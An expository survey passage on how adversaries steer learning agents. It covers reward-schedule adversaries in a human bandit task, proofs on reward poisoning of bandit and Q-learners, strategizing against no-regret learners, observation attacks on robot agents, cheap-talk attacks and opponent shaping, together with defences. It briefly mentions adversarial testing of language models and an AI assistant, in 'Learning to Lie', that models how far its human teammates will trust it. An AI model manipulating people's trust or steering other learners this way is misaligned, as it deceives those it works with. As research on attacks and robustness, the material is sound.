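A smaller version of the bandit task, with ten trials and three rewards per action, shows why timing matters. The learner starts by choosing the target action and switches to the other action after two unrewarded choices in a row.

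One schedule puts the target action's rewards on trials 2, 4 and 6 and the other action's on trials 1, 2 and 3. Another puts the target action's rewards on trials 1 to 3 and the other action's on trials 8 to 10. In the table, T marks a choice of the target action, O a choice of the other action, and a plus sign a rewarded choice.

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
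| Spaced rewards | T | T+ | T | T+ | T | T+ | T | T | O | O |
| Early rewards | T+ | T+ | T+ | T | T | O | O | T | T | O+ |

The spaced schedule produces 8 target choices and the early schedule produces 7. Early target rewards hold the learner on the target for only five trials at first, and it would have stayed just as long without the reward on trial 1. In the spaced schedule, each reward arrives just before the learner would have left the target.

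The budget rules would also produce the early schedule if an adversary assigned its target rewards as fast as possible and never chose to assign any to the other action. After trial 7, the other action would have three rewards left with three trials to go, so the task would assign it one on every remaining trial.

No schedule can produce more than 8 target choices. Three rewards can keep this learner on the target for at most eight trials in a row, with one unrewarded choice before each reward and two after the last. The learner must therefore switch to the other action by trial 9, and it then chooses that action at least twice before it returns or the session ends.

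In the spaced schedule, the adversary assigns three rewards to each action. It assigns the other action's rewards on trials when the learner is certain to choose the target, so the learner never sees them. Dezfouli and colleagues call this "burning" rewards. As a result, the learner receives three rewards from eight choices of the target and none from two choices of the other action.

Real learners are less predictable, so they may find some of the nontarget rewards that the adversary tries to burn. If the adversary assigns all 25 nontarget rewards on trials when the learner has an 80% chance of choosing the target, the learner will find about five. At a 95% chance, it will find only one or two. The adversary may therefore do better to strengthen the learner's preference for the target before burning many rewards.

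### Playing against a real learner

When a volunteer plays the bandit task, the learner model only tracks the volunteer's choices instead of making its own. After each choice, the web page sends the action to a server, where the learner model updates its internal state from the action and its outcome. The adversary then uses the new state to assign the rewards for the next trial.

Tracking a person is easier than simulating one, because each update uses the choice the person made, even if the model predicted a different one. But the model's weights stay fixed, so it may keep mispredicting someone who responds unusually to rewards.

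The same arrangement works for other learners. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used it on language models in *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*. They fitted a learner model to each language model's choices and trained an adversary against it by deep Q-learning, under the same reward budget. In *Learning to Lie*, the adversary is an AI assistant that uses a fitted model to predict how far its human teammates will trust it.

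A closed-loop adversary receives the learner's choices as they happen, while an open-loop adversary acts without them. The difference matters most when a learner does something unexpected. Suppose the learner in the ten-trial example is on the spaced schedule and picks the non-target action by mistake on trial 3. It collects a reward that the adversary meant to go uncollected, then repeats that action until two unrewarded choices send it back to the target on trial 6.

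An open-loop adversary would keep to its schedule. The learner would not see the target reward on trial 4, and the one on trial 6 would keep the learner on the target only until trial 8, so the session would end with 5 target choices. A closed-loop adversary could save both remaining target rewards until the learner returned to the target, then assign them on trials 7 and 9. The learner would then stay on the target to the end, for a total of 7 target choices.

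Dezfouli and colleagues made their go/no-go adversary open-loop. Its only inputs are the trial number and how many signals of each kind it has shown. During training, its reward depends on the learner model's mistakes, so it can learn when errors are likely on average. During the experiment, it receives no information about the participant's responses, so they can't affect the order of the signals. The order can still differ between participants because the adversary's policy is probabilistic.

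Trials in this task follow each other too quickly for a round trip to a server, so Dezfouli and colleagues ran the adversary in the volunteer's web browser. An open-loop adversary could draw the whole sequence of signals before the session begins, and would then need no live connection.

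## What mathematics proves about steering a learning algorithm

When the learner is a simple algorithm with known rules, an adversary may not need training. Researchers can write down a strategy and prove how often the learner will choose the target action and how much interference that will take. Most of these proofs concern bandit problems in which each action has a stable average reward and the adversary changes rewards before they reach the learner. Computer scientists usually call such an adversary an attacker.

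### Regret

The standard measure of a bandit algorithm is its regret, the reward it gives up by not choosing the best action every time. If μ* is the average reward of the best action and μ(aₜ) that of the action chosen in round t, then over T rounds

regret = Σ (μ* − μ(aₜ))

Suppose one action gives an average reward of 0.6 and another 0.5. A learner that chooses the second action 50 times in 10,000 rounds has a regret of 50 × 0.1 = 5. A learner that chooses by tossing a coin has a regret of about 500, which grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. A good algorithm has sublinear regret, meaning that its regret per round shrinks toward zero. The regret of the best algorithms grows only with the logarithm of T, so it roughly doubles between 10,000 rounds and 100 million.

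### Lowering the rewards of the other actions

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) showed that low regret makes these algorithms possible to steer with a small total change to their rewards. In each round, the learner chooses an action and the environment produces a reward. The attacker sees both and can change the reward by any amount before the learner receives it. The size of the attack is the sum of these changes. The attack succeeds if the learner chooses the target in all but o(T) of the T rounds, meaning that the number of exceptions grows more slowly than T.

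An attacker that knew the average rewards could easily steer the learner. If the target action's average reward is 0.5 and the other action's is 0.6, the attacker can subtract 0.2 whenever the learner chooses the other action. The target then looks better to the learner, at 0.5 against 0.4. An algorithm with logarithmic regret will choose the other action only about log T times over T rounds, and the attacker alters rewards only in those rounds. Raising the target's rewards would also work, but the attacker would then have to alter them in almost every round.

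Jun and colleagues designed attacks that don't require the attacker to know the average rewards in advance. The attacker knows which algorithm the learner uses and how noisy the rewards are, and it estimates the rest from the rewards it sees.

One of the algorithms they attacked is ε-greedy, which tries each action once, then picks at random with probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest average reward so far. In their simulation with two actions, ε was 1/t in round t, so random picks became steadily rarer. Whenever the learner tries the non-target action, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that action's average below the target's by a safety margin. The learner then picks the non-target action only when it picks at random.

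Over 10,000 rounds, a learner that explores with probability 1/t explores in about 8 rounds after the first two tries. Half of these land on the non-target action, so the learner chooses it about five times, including the first try. This is close to the simulation, in which the learner chose the target 9,994 times with the attack and 6 times without it. If the non-target action's true average reward is 0.6 and the attacker keeps its average at 0.4, the attacker removes about 1 unit of reward in total over five tries. Running for 100,000 rounds would add only about one more try, from which the attacker would remove another 0.2.

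The safety margin guards against a chance run of low rewards that pulls the target's average down. The margin shrinks as the learner chooses the target more often, because the average becomes more reliable. With the simulation's settings, Jun and colleagues' formula gives a margin of about 0.67 after one choice of the target and 0.04 after a thousand.

They also attacked UCB, short for upper confidence bound, which has no random exploration. UCB scores each action by

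average so far + 3σ√(log t / n)

where σ measures the noise and n is the number of times the learner has tried the action. It then picks the highest score. The second term is a bonus that rises slowly while the learner neglects an action, so every action eventually gets another try. The attacker has to push the other averages far enough below the target's to outweigh this bonus. In one simulation of 10 million rounds, the learner departed from the target only twice.

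The total change this attack made to the rewards was again logarithmic unless the attacker knew T in advance. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, removed that condition by widening part of the margin by 10% with each further try of a non-target action. The total change now grows with √(log T), which rises by only about 40% between 10,000 rounds and 100 million. Zuo also proved that no attack on UCB can do much better, and that an attack on ε-greedy with this kind of exploration must change the rewards by a total of at least the order of log T. Random exploration therefore gives some protection, because the attacker has to alter the rewards from tries it cannot prevent.

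An attacker may not need to know the learner's algorithm. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2019) presents an adaptive attack that works on any bandit algorithm.

### When rewards have limits

These attacks sometimes require reporting a very low reward, which may be impossible. If the reward is a click on a news article, the attacker can report 0 or 1 but not −3. An attacker may also be unable to alter genuine data. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025) studies an attacker that can only add fake interactions with rewards in the permitted range. The amount of manipulation it needs still grows more slowly than T, although the proof assumes that the learner doesn't filter or audit its feedback.

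Limits matter most when the target itself pays close to the lowest possible reward, since the attacker then has no room to push the other actions below it. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) analyses this case for a UCB learner that starts from a log of past choices, which the attacker has corrupted. The attacker must raise the target's average by some amount ρ above the minimum, and must supply enough minimum rewards for the other actions that their exploration bonuses fall below ρ. For K actions whose rewards span a range R, the cost is about

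Tρ/R + 9σ²(K − 1) log T / ρ²

The first term is the corruption needed to raise the target, and the second is the corruption needed to suppress the other actions. A larger ρ increases the first and reduces the second. With the ρ that minimizes their sum, total corruption grows roughly as T^(2/3), and two thirds of it is used to raise the target. For two actions with rewards between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.5, a million rounds would require about 59,000 corrupted records. The attack still needs less corruption per round as T grows, but the total is far larger than the few changes that suffice when rewards have no limits.

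### Learners that move between states

In a bandit problem, the learner's choice affects only its reward. In general reinforcement learning, the choice also affects the next state, so an attacker may have to lead the learner to a particular state before changing what it does there.

Zhang and colleagues proved when this is possible for an attacker that knows the environment and can read the Q-learner's table of values, but can change each reward by at most Δ. Let G be the largest advantage that the best action has over the target action in any state where they differ, counting future rewards. With a discount factor γ, changes of at most Δ per step can shift a long-run value by at most Δ/(1 − γ) in either direction. The attacker can lower one action and raise another, so it must fail in the long run if

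Δ < (1 − γ)G/2

The adversary is guaranteed to succeed if Δ > (1 + γ)G/2. The proofs assume that the learner keeps visiting every state and action and that its learning rate shrinks in a standard way.

A row of five states illustrates these limits. The learner lost 0.1 for each move and gained 1 for reaching the goal at the right-hand end, but the attacker wanted it to walk left into the wall when it was in the leftmost state. With γ = 0.9, the lower limit was 0.0069 and the upper limit 0.132. The theory does not establish what happens between them, though attacks with Δ = 0.1 succeeded in simulation.

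Watching the learner can make the attack much faster. A non-adaptive attacker changes rewards according to the current state and action alone, so it must wait for the learner to reach the target states by itself. In the worst case, this wait grows exponentially with the number of states. An adaptive attacker also uses the learner's current values to guide the learner to each target state in turn. If there are few target states and Δ is large enough, the time needed grows only polynomially, for example with the square of the number of states. In the five-state example, the learner's values disagreed with the target policy for about 9,430 rounds under a non-adaptive attack with Δ = 0.2, and for 30 rounds under an adaptive attack with Δ = 1. Part of the difference comes from the larger Δ. At Δ = 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better than non-adaptive ones.

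Such proofs don't guarantee that training will find a good attack. When Zhang and colleagues trained an adaptive attacker from scratch by deep reinforcement learning in four experiments, it never got the learner to adopt all the target actions, probably because some states were rarely visited. Starting the training from the hand-designed attack solved this. In one experiment, the combination took about 500 steps, compared with 1,000 for the hand-designed attack alone.

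Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, made the opposite assumption about knowledge. Their attacker knows the environment's rewards and transition probabilities but not the learner's algorithm. It only has to know that the learner has sublinear regret, measured against the best long-run average reward. The attack has two steps:

1. Design a modified environment in which the target policy beats every other policy by some margin.
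2. Give the learner feedback from the modified environment instead of the real one.

A low-regret learner rarely departs from the best policy, which in the modified environment is the target policy. To keep the cost low, the attacker leaves the outcomes of the target actions unchanged. It then incurs a cost only when the learner takes a different action, so the average cost per round falls toward zero. The total cost of versions of the attack without this restriction grew in proportion to time.

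Rakhsha and colleagues proved that in step 1 the attacker needs to compare the target only with policies that differ from it in a single state. With 100 states and two actions in each, that means checking 100 policies out of 2¹⁰⁰. An attacker that controls rewards can always find a suitable environment, but one that controls only the transitions between states may not, because if every state gives the same reward, changing where the learner goes doesn't change how much reward it gets.

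*Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies an attacker that faces a series of learners and at the outset knows neither their algorithms nor the environment. This attacker provably performs nearly as well as one that knows both.

Some environments nonetheless resist attacks that use little tampering. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies problems in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on a list of features. Suppose a learner assumes that a drug's benefit changes in a straight line with the dose, and chooses among 10, 20 and 30 mg. On any straight line, the value at 20 mg is the average of the other two, so no change to the line can make 20 mg the single best dose. The paper's general test for this obstacle checks whether any permitted rewards would make the target strictly best while leaving the target's own rewards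 unchanged. If none would, there is a standard learner without special defences that an attacker can't steer with total tampering that grows more slowly than T. The test assumes that the attacker knows the environment, and its guarantee applies only as far as the linear description is accurate.

### Playing against a no-regret learner

An adversary can also steer a learner without falsifying anything. In a repeated game, each player's move helps to determine the other's reward, so one player can choose its moves with the other's learning in mind. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) examines how much a player can gain by doing this.

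The learner here is "no-regret", meaning that its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, even if its rewards follow no stable pattern. Regret is how far the learner's total reward falls short of what the best single action would have earned if played in every round against the same moves. This comparison differs slightly from the one used for bandits with stable rewards.

The benchmark for the adversary is the Stackelberg value, which is the most it could earn per round if it had to announce a fixed mix of moves and the learner then chose its best reply. Deng and colleagues proved that the adversary can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner, provided that none of the learner's actions is redundant. An action is redundant if some mix of the others always does at least as well.

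Whether the adversary can earn more depends on the learner. Many common algorithms are mean-based, meaning they nearly always play the action with the highest total payoff so far. Deng and colleagues constructed a game in which such a learner does badly. Each cell gives the adversary's payoff and then the learner's, with 0.1 replacing a very small number in the original.

| Adversary's move | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
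|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The adversary does best when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But if it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, and the adversary loses 2 per round. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, its average payoff is at most 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

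Over 1,000 rounds, the adversary can instead play Top 500 times and then Bottom 500 times. By round 500, the totals for Left, Mid and Right are 50, −500 and 0, so the learner plays Left. Bottom then lowers Left's total by 1 per round and raises Mid's by 1. After 50 rounds of Bottom, Left falls behind Right, but Mid doesn't catch up with Right until the end. The learner therefore plays Right for about 450 rounds. The adversary earns 2 in each of them, which averages 0.9 per round over the whole game.

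The learner has no regret in the sense defined above. It earns 0 in total, and always playing Left, Mid or Right would have earned −450, 0 and 0 respectively. But it would have earned about 450 more by playing Mid every time it played Right. Swap regret measures such missed gains by allowing a separate replacement for each action. A no-swap-regret learner's swap regret grows more slowly than T.

Against a no-swap-regret learner, the adversary can't earn more than the Stackelberg value in the long run. In the rounds where the learner played Right, the adversary used some mix of moves. Right must be close to the best reply to that mix, or the learner would have swap regret. The adversary could therefore have announced the same mix and received the same reply, so its average payoff in those rounds can't exceed the Stackelberg value by much. The same holds for each of the learner's other actions.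 According to *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024), the best long-run response to such a learner is to play the Stackelberg strategy in every round.

*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves the converse, that for any algorithm without low swap regret, there is some game in which an adversary can earn more than the Stackelberg value per round on average. The adversary needs to know the payoffs and design the game to suit the algorithm. In the example above, it needs to know only that the learner is mean-based. It can fix its moves in advance, so it can be open-loop.

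Deng and colleagues proved that no-regret learning is also enough to protect the learner if the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, or if the learner has only two actions. This theorem does not cover the two-action bandit task of Dezfouli and colleagues, because the reward budget links the rounds and the task lasts only 100 trials.

The learner's protection can take a very long time to take effect. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the adversary's earnings approach the Stackelberg value very slowly. It also notes that games with private information or several stages require stronger conditions than no swap regret. The adversary's guarantee has limits too. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) describes a game with two no-regret learners in which the adversary earns less than its Stackelberg value.

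### Defences and their price

A corruption-robust bandit algorithm limits the damage from altered rewards. If C is the total amount of corruption and Δₖ is the gap between the best action and action k, the best regret for ordinary bandits that *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) lists is of the order

C + Σ log T / Δₖ

With no corruption, only the usual logarithmic term remains, so robustness worsens the bound by at most a constant factor. The bound is weaker if the learner can revise its choices only between a few large batches of rounds. For the framework's own algorithm with M batches, the bound multiplies C by T^(1/(M+3)), which is about 4 for seven batches and a million rounds.

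An attacker that waits to see the learner's choice can do more damage. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024) proves that such an attacker, with budget C, can force a regret of order KC on any algorithm with K actions. Suppose one of ten actions always gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. An attacker with C = 100 reports 0 whenever the learner picks the good action. All ten actions look identical, so the learner picks the good one only once in ten rounds on average. Each false report uses 1 unit of the budget, which therefore lasts about 1,000 rounds, and in that time the learner's choices lose it about 900 units of reward. The same paper gives algorithms whose regret matches this limit, the lowest any algorithm can guarantee.

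Robust algorithms can't stop an attacker who can change rewards without limit, but they greatly increase the total change needed to steer them. In the earlier example with rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, a learner that chooses the target in nearly all of 10,000 rounds has a regret of about 1,000. If a robust algorithm's regret is around KC, where K is the number of choices (here two) and C is the total change to the rewards, the attacker needs a total change of about 500, ignoring constant factors, compared with about 1 against ε-greedy.

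Corruption does more damage in more complex problems. For learners that estimate rewards from d features, *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) gives the optimal regret as about d√T + dC, so the same corruption adds ten times as much regret with ten features as with one. Most work on such learners assumes that extreme rewards are rare, and this paper is part of an effort to relax that assumption.

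Another defence is to check some of the rewards at their source. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (2021) notes that checking every reward would make an attack useless but would usually cost too much, and examines how few checks would be enough. The designer of the environment can also help by choosing rewards that clearly separate good actions from bad ones. Zhang and colleagues' lower limit rises with the gap between the two, so such a reward scheme is harder to corrupt.

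### What "exploitable" means

The attacks on low-regret learners work because these learners learn well from their rewards. A learner that ignored its rewards would be immune to all these attacks but useless. Rakhsha and colleagues note that their problem is mathematically equivalent to machine teaching, in which a teacher designs a learner's experience so that it acquires a chosen policy. An attacker misleads the learner by exploiting the same responsiveness that a teacher uses to help it.

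The ε-greedy learner in the example gives up about 1,000 units of real reward, yet its choices are sensible given the data it receives. It assumes that each action has a stable average reward and that the reported rewards are genuine. The second assumption is false, but the learner had no way to check it, so being steered does not by itself show that the learner is irrational.

The laboratory bandit task separates steering from loss even more clearly. The attackers in these theorems alter rewards, and try to alter as few as possible. The laboratory adversary alters nothing and must assign a fixed number of genuine rewards to each action, so a logarithmic bound on the amount of alteration doesn't show how well it can steer. The learner may also lose nothing by being steered. In the ten-trial example with spaced rewards, the learner chose the target eight times and collected three rewards,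 the same number it would have collected by always choosing either action. It had a bias of 80% and no regret against the best single action.

A person could avoid being steered in that task by tossing a coin, and would on average get at least as many rewards as by always choosing one side. But the person doesn't know that the two sides have equal reward budgets. If one side gave a reward 60% of the time and the other 40%, tossing a coin would yield about 50 rewards in 100 trials, while quickly finding the better side could yield nearly 60. A learner can reasonably assume that rewards are stable if they are stable in most of the situations it meets.

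A learner is more reasonably called flawed if it could have avoided the loss by using its own records, without doing worse elsewhere. The mean-based learner in Deng and colleagues' game comes close to meeting this condition. After it switches to Right, Mid gains on Right in its totals every round, and a known procedure converts any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret. But the guarantee applies to the long run, and the converted algorithm might learn too slowly to help in a short game. It would be fairer to compare a person who makes 100 choices with a learner that faces the same adversary and makes the best possible use of the outcomes it has seen. If the adversary steered that learner just as strongly, a high bias in people would not be evidence of a mistake.

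## Simulations with artificial learners

The proofs for bandit algorithms don't cover the laboratory bandit task, but researchers can simulate it. They program the learner's rule, run an adversary against it thousands of times and count how often it makes the target choice.

Dan and Loewenstein simulated a Q-learner this way when they announced their competition. Their simplest schedule, based on the idea that first impressions last, puts all 25 target rewards at the start and all 25 nontarget rewards at the end. With this schedule, the Q-learner chose the target 55% of the time, barely more than chance.

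A rough calculation shows why. By trial 25 the target's value is close to 1, but neither action is rewarded for the next 50 trials. With a learning rate of 0.2, seven unrewarded choices reduce a value of 0.95 to 0.2. The learner then has little reason to prefer either action until trial 76, when every choice of the other action is rewarded. A learner that chose the target on 23 of the first 25 trials, 28 of the middle 50 and 4 of the last 25 would end with a bias of 55%.

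Dan and Loewenstein then used a computer search to find the static schedule that worked best on the Q-learner, and this schedule raised the bias to 64%. A neural network trained to assign each reward in response to the learner's past choices reached 70%. With an accurate model, the best dynamic schedule can't be worse than the best static one, because a dynamic schedule can assign the same rewards as the static one whatever the learner chooses.

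An inaccurate model removes most of this advantage. When Dan and Loewenstein optimised the schedules for CATIE, the hand-built model that compares the present with similar moments in the past, the Q-learner's bias was only 53% with the static schedule and 52% with the dynamic one. Both schedules did slightly worse than the simple one, which used no model.

### Steering a Q-learner without knowing its rule

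Dezfouli and colleagues tested whether an adversary could do as well without knowing that its target was a Q-learner. They fitted a learner model to 1,000 simulated Q-learners with Dan and Loewenstein's parameters and trained an adversary against it. The adversary achieved a bias of 73.8% against the learner model and 73.4% against actual Q-learners.

The gap of 0.4 points means that errors in the learner model barely reduced the adversary's performance. The gap was over six points with people, who are much harder to copy than a Q-learner. Two numbers summarise everything a Q-learner has learned, and all 1,000 simulated learners followed the same rule. The result therefore shows that the two-step method works when the learner is simple and the data are plentiful.

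Dezfouli and colleagues describe their result as similar to Dan and Loewenstein's 70%. Their slightly higher figure suggests that Dan and Loewenstein's network, which knew the learner's rule, had not found the best dynamic schedule, because an adversary that knows the rule could copy any strategy found without it.

In the first half of the two sessions that Dezfouli and colleagues plot, the adversary assigns only a few target rewards and no nontarget rewards. This keeps the chance of a target choice at around 70 to 80%. Toward the end, it assigns the nontarget rewards whenever the learner is more likely than not to choose the target. It also assigns target rewards more often, to offset the nontarget rewards that the learner finds.

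Few early rewards are enough because of how Q-learning updates values. Each unrewarded choice of the nontarget action moves its value closer to zero, and that value doesn't change when the learner chooses the target. With an inverse temperature of 5, the learner picks the target 75% of the time if the target's value is 0.22 higher. Once the nontarget value is near zero, the adversary can maintain that gap by rewarding the target on about 22% of trials. That takes about 11 rewards over 50 trials and leaves 14 for the second half.

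The adversary can limit the effect of the nontarget rewards by leaving them until late. A reward found on trial 20 raises the nontarget action's value and can lead the learner to choose that action again at any point in the remaining 80 trials, while one found on trial 95 can affect only the last five choices.

### What happens when the adversary meets a different learner

The table sets the results of swapping Dezfouli and colleagues' two bandit adversaries beside the other simulations of the task.

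| Simulated learner | What the schedule or adversary was built for | Bias | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | No model, target rewards first | 55% | Dan and Loewenstein |
| Q-learner | Q-learner, static | 64% | Dan and Loewenstein |
| Q-learner | Q-learner, dynamic | 70% | Dan and Loewenstein |
| Q-learner | CATIE, static | 53% | Dan and Loewenstein |
| Q-learner | CATIE, dynamic | 52% | Dan and Loewenstein |
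| Model of Q-learners | Model of Q-learners | 73.8% | Dezfouli and colleagues |
| Model of Q-learners | Model of people | 55.2% | Dezfouli and colleagues |
| Model of people | Model of people | 76.4% | Dezfouli and colleagues |
| Model of people | Model of Q-learners | 58.1% | Dezfouli and colleagues |

The adversary built for people gained 5.2 points over chance against the model of Q-learners, about 22% of the 23.8 points gained by the adversary built for that model. The adversary built for Q-learners achieved about 31% of the possible gain against the model of people. Dan and Loewenstein's CATIE schedules achieved 21% of the possible gain in the static case and 10% in the dynamic one.

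The transfer is poor partly because the same reward affects learners differently. The adversary built for people often opens with an unbroken run of target rewards. Against a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.2, this wastes much of the budget, because a reward raises an action's value by 0.16 when that value is 0.2 but by only 0.02 when it is 0.9.

The adversary may also mispredict the learner's next choice. The two learner models have different numbers of cells, so an adversary built to take one model's internal state as input can't use the other's directly. In the swap, each adversary presumably kept its original model to follow the session. That model would process a Q-learner's choices as though a person had made them, so the adversary might assign nontarget rewards just when the learner was about to find them.

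A high bias in one learner is therefore weak evidence that another learner can be steered in the same way. Some of the effect carries over, since all the mismatched adversaries stayed above 50%, but the simple schedule, which needs no training, did about as well on a Q-learner. Someone unsure how a learner works might do better with a simple schedule than with one optimised for a model that may be wrong.

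Dan and Loewenstein's proposal to test models by steering choices relies on this sensitivity. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) reports that steering is an effective way to compare cognitive models.

### Altering what a trained agent observes

Deep reinforcement learning agents, which rely on neural networks, can control a robot or play a video game. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained adversaries to attack agents that control four simulated walking robots. The adversary can change each sensor reading the agent receives by at most a small fixed amount, but it does not directly change the robot's true position or movement.

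Because the victim has finished learning and its policy is fixed, the victim and its environment form a single Markov decision process for the adversary, as the frozen learner model does in the bandit task. The adversary can learn which false observations do the most harm by running the victim many times, without seeing inside the victim's network.

The adversary's reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed, so it has no target action and learns to make the robot fail in whatever way lowers the victim's reward the most. The table gives average rewards over 50 runs for an ordinary agent and for one with the defence described below.

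| Robot | Ordinary agent, no attack | Ordinary agent, random noise | Ordinary agent, trained adversary | Defended agent, no attack | Defended agent, strongest attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 636 | 3,291 | 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,086 | 3,842 | 3,239 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | −872 | 5,359 | 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | −660 | 6,157 | 4,806 |

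Random noise reduced the Ant robot's reward by only 7%, but the trained adversary made the robot walk backwards with changes to its readings no larger than the noise. The strongest earlier attack had only slowed it almost to a standstill, with a reward of 268. The trained adversary did more harm because it can plan ahead, choosing each false reading for its effect on later steps.

An adversary can mislead an agent through its observations even when the agent has no neural network, so these attacks don't depend solely on the known tendency of small image changes to mislead image classifiers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also attacked an agent that crossed a small grid toward a goal, using a table with the best move for each square. The adversary repeatedly led the agent into a trap by reporting a neighboring square instead of the true one, although every move was correct for the square the agent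 observed.

An agent that remembers its last few observations and moves can notice when a reported position doesn't follow from them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues computed a policy with eight memory states for the same grid, and it earned nearly the full reward despite the adversary.

Their defence for the robots alternates between training the adversary against a frozen agent and training the agent against the frozen adversary. The best version also gives the agent a network with memory and penalises it if small changes in its readings cause large changes in its actions. All three parts mattered for the Ant robot. Under the strongest attack, it scored −513 with memory alone, 716 with memory and alternating training, and 3,765 with the penalty added.

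These attacks are closer to fooling a classifier than to the steering in the bandit task. The victim doesn't update its policy, so the damage ends when the false readings stop.

### Adding messages while the victim learns

*Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi et al., 2022) studies an adversary that acts on a victim that is still learning. The adversary can only append a few numbers to what the victim observes. It can't hide or change the real observations, alter the rewards, or see the victim's actions. In Cartpole, where the victim balances a pole on a moving cart, the victim receives four numbers from the environment and two from the adversary. The paper compares such messages to advertisements on an interactive billboard that appears in the background of a self-driving car's training data.

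Each situation must also come with the same message throughout the victim's training. Lu and colleagues proved that, under this restriction, the adversary cannot influence a learner that keeps a separate table entry for every combination of situation and message, provided that the learner's initial policy doesn't depend on the message. For such a learner, the message is just part of the situation's label, so changing it doesn't affect what the learner finds in that situation.

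A neural network uses the same weights for many situations, so learning about one can change its behavior in another. The adversary can choose messages that make this interference worse. Lu and colleagues measured the interference in Cartpole by comparing the weight changes the victim would make after different parts of an attempt. With the adversary's messages, the changes from early moments conflicted with those from late ones, and victims learned much less than victims that received only zeros. When Lu and colleagues trained the message sender to help, the changes supported each other and victims learned faster.

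Lu and colleagues trained the adversary with evolution strategies, a method that makes many slightly different copies of the adversary and shifts its weights toward the copies that score best. To score a copy, they had to train new victims from scratch with its messages. In Cartpole this took 8,388,608 victims, which they trained in two hours on four graphics processors.

Lu and colleagues also compared this adversary with one that kept learning alongside a single victim. The second adversary could change its messages during training and practise on the victim's current policy. It ultimately did less harm because the victim learned to ignore its messages. They attribute this to the fact that the second adversary did not account for how the victim's policy would develop over the long term.

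In another experiment, a victim learned to move a robot arm to a blue circle while an adversary sent it messages, teaching its network to associate certain ones with certain movements. After training, a second adversary used those associations to send the arm to a yellow circle of its own choosing. It did nearly as well as an agent that controlled the arm directly, although it had never practised on that victim. The messages sent during training had made the victim easier to control. When those messages were random instead, even an adversary allowed to practise on the trained victim could not fully control the arm.

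The adversary depends on its victims learning in roughly the same way as those it trained on. All the victims used the same learning algorithm, and each new victim used the settings that the adversary had practised on. Lu and colleagues plotted how ten separately trained victims in another task responded to the learned messages, and the responses were almost the same. This consistency explains how the adversary could control a new victim at the first attempt, but it may not extend to victims with a different algorithm.

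### Shaping another player's learning

An adversary can also influence a learner by playing a game with it. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) trained agents to do this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player cooperates or defects. Each scores −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 0 and the other scores −3.

The victim is a "naive learner". After each episode of repeated play, it adjusts its policy by one step in the direction that would have raised its score against the adversary's latest policy. The adversary treats each episode as one step in a longer game of 100 episodes. At each step, it observes both players' latest policies, chooses its own policy for the next episode and receives the score from that episode. It can therefore accept a poor score in one episode if this changes the victim's policy in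 a way that helps the adversary later.

When two naive learners played each other, they mostly defected and averaged −1.98 each. When the trained adversary played a naive learner, the adversary averaged −0.51 and the learner averaged −2.14. The adversary began by copying the learner's previous move, which made cooperation worthwhile for the learner. Once the learner was cooperating often enough, the adversary alternated between defecting outright and following a policy that still rewarded cooperation but took most of the gains.

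The victim could have guaranteed itself −2 by always defecting, so it did worse than it had to. Its weakness resembles that of the mean-based learner in Deng and colleagues' game. It responds to the adversary's past behavior, and the adversary changes that behavior before the victim has adjusted.

Learning faster did not fully protect the victim. Lu and colleagues tested a victim that saw the adversary's next policy in advance and calculated its best reply. The adversary still averaged −0.71, better than the −1 it would get from mutual cooperation. It found policies that made cooperation the victim's best reply, even though the adversary received the larger share.

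An older method, LOLA, calculates how its own policy will affect the opponent's next learning step, using an exact model of how the opponent learns. It averaged only −1.30 against the naive learner. Lu and colleagues suspect that LOLA did worse because it looks only one learning step ahead.

Planning ahead is less useful if the opponent acts first. In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other. A driver who swerves loses a little, but both lose 100 if they crash. After its first update, LOLA often committed to driving straight, and the adversary, which had to start from a random policy, averaged −0.94 against LOLA's 0.87. When Lu and colleagues let the adversary choose its opening policy, it averaged 0.5 and LOLA averaged −1.5.

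The method also worked in the Coin Game, where two players collect red and blue coins on a small grid. A player gains one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's color, the opponent loses two points. The adversary could see only the results of past play, not the victim's policy. It scored 44.26 and the victim scored −24.62, whereas two ordinary learners scored 4.25 each. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) later used a simplified version of the method.

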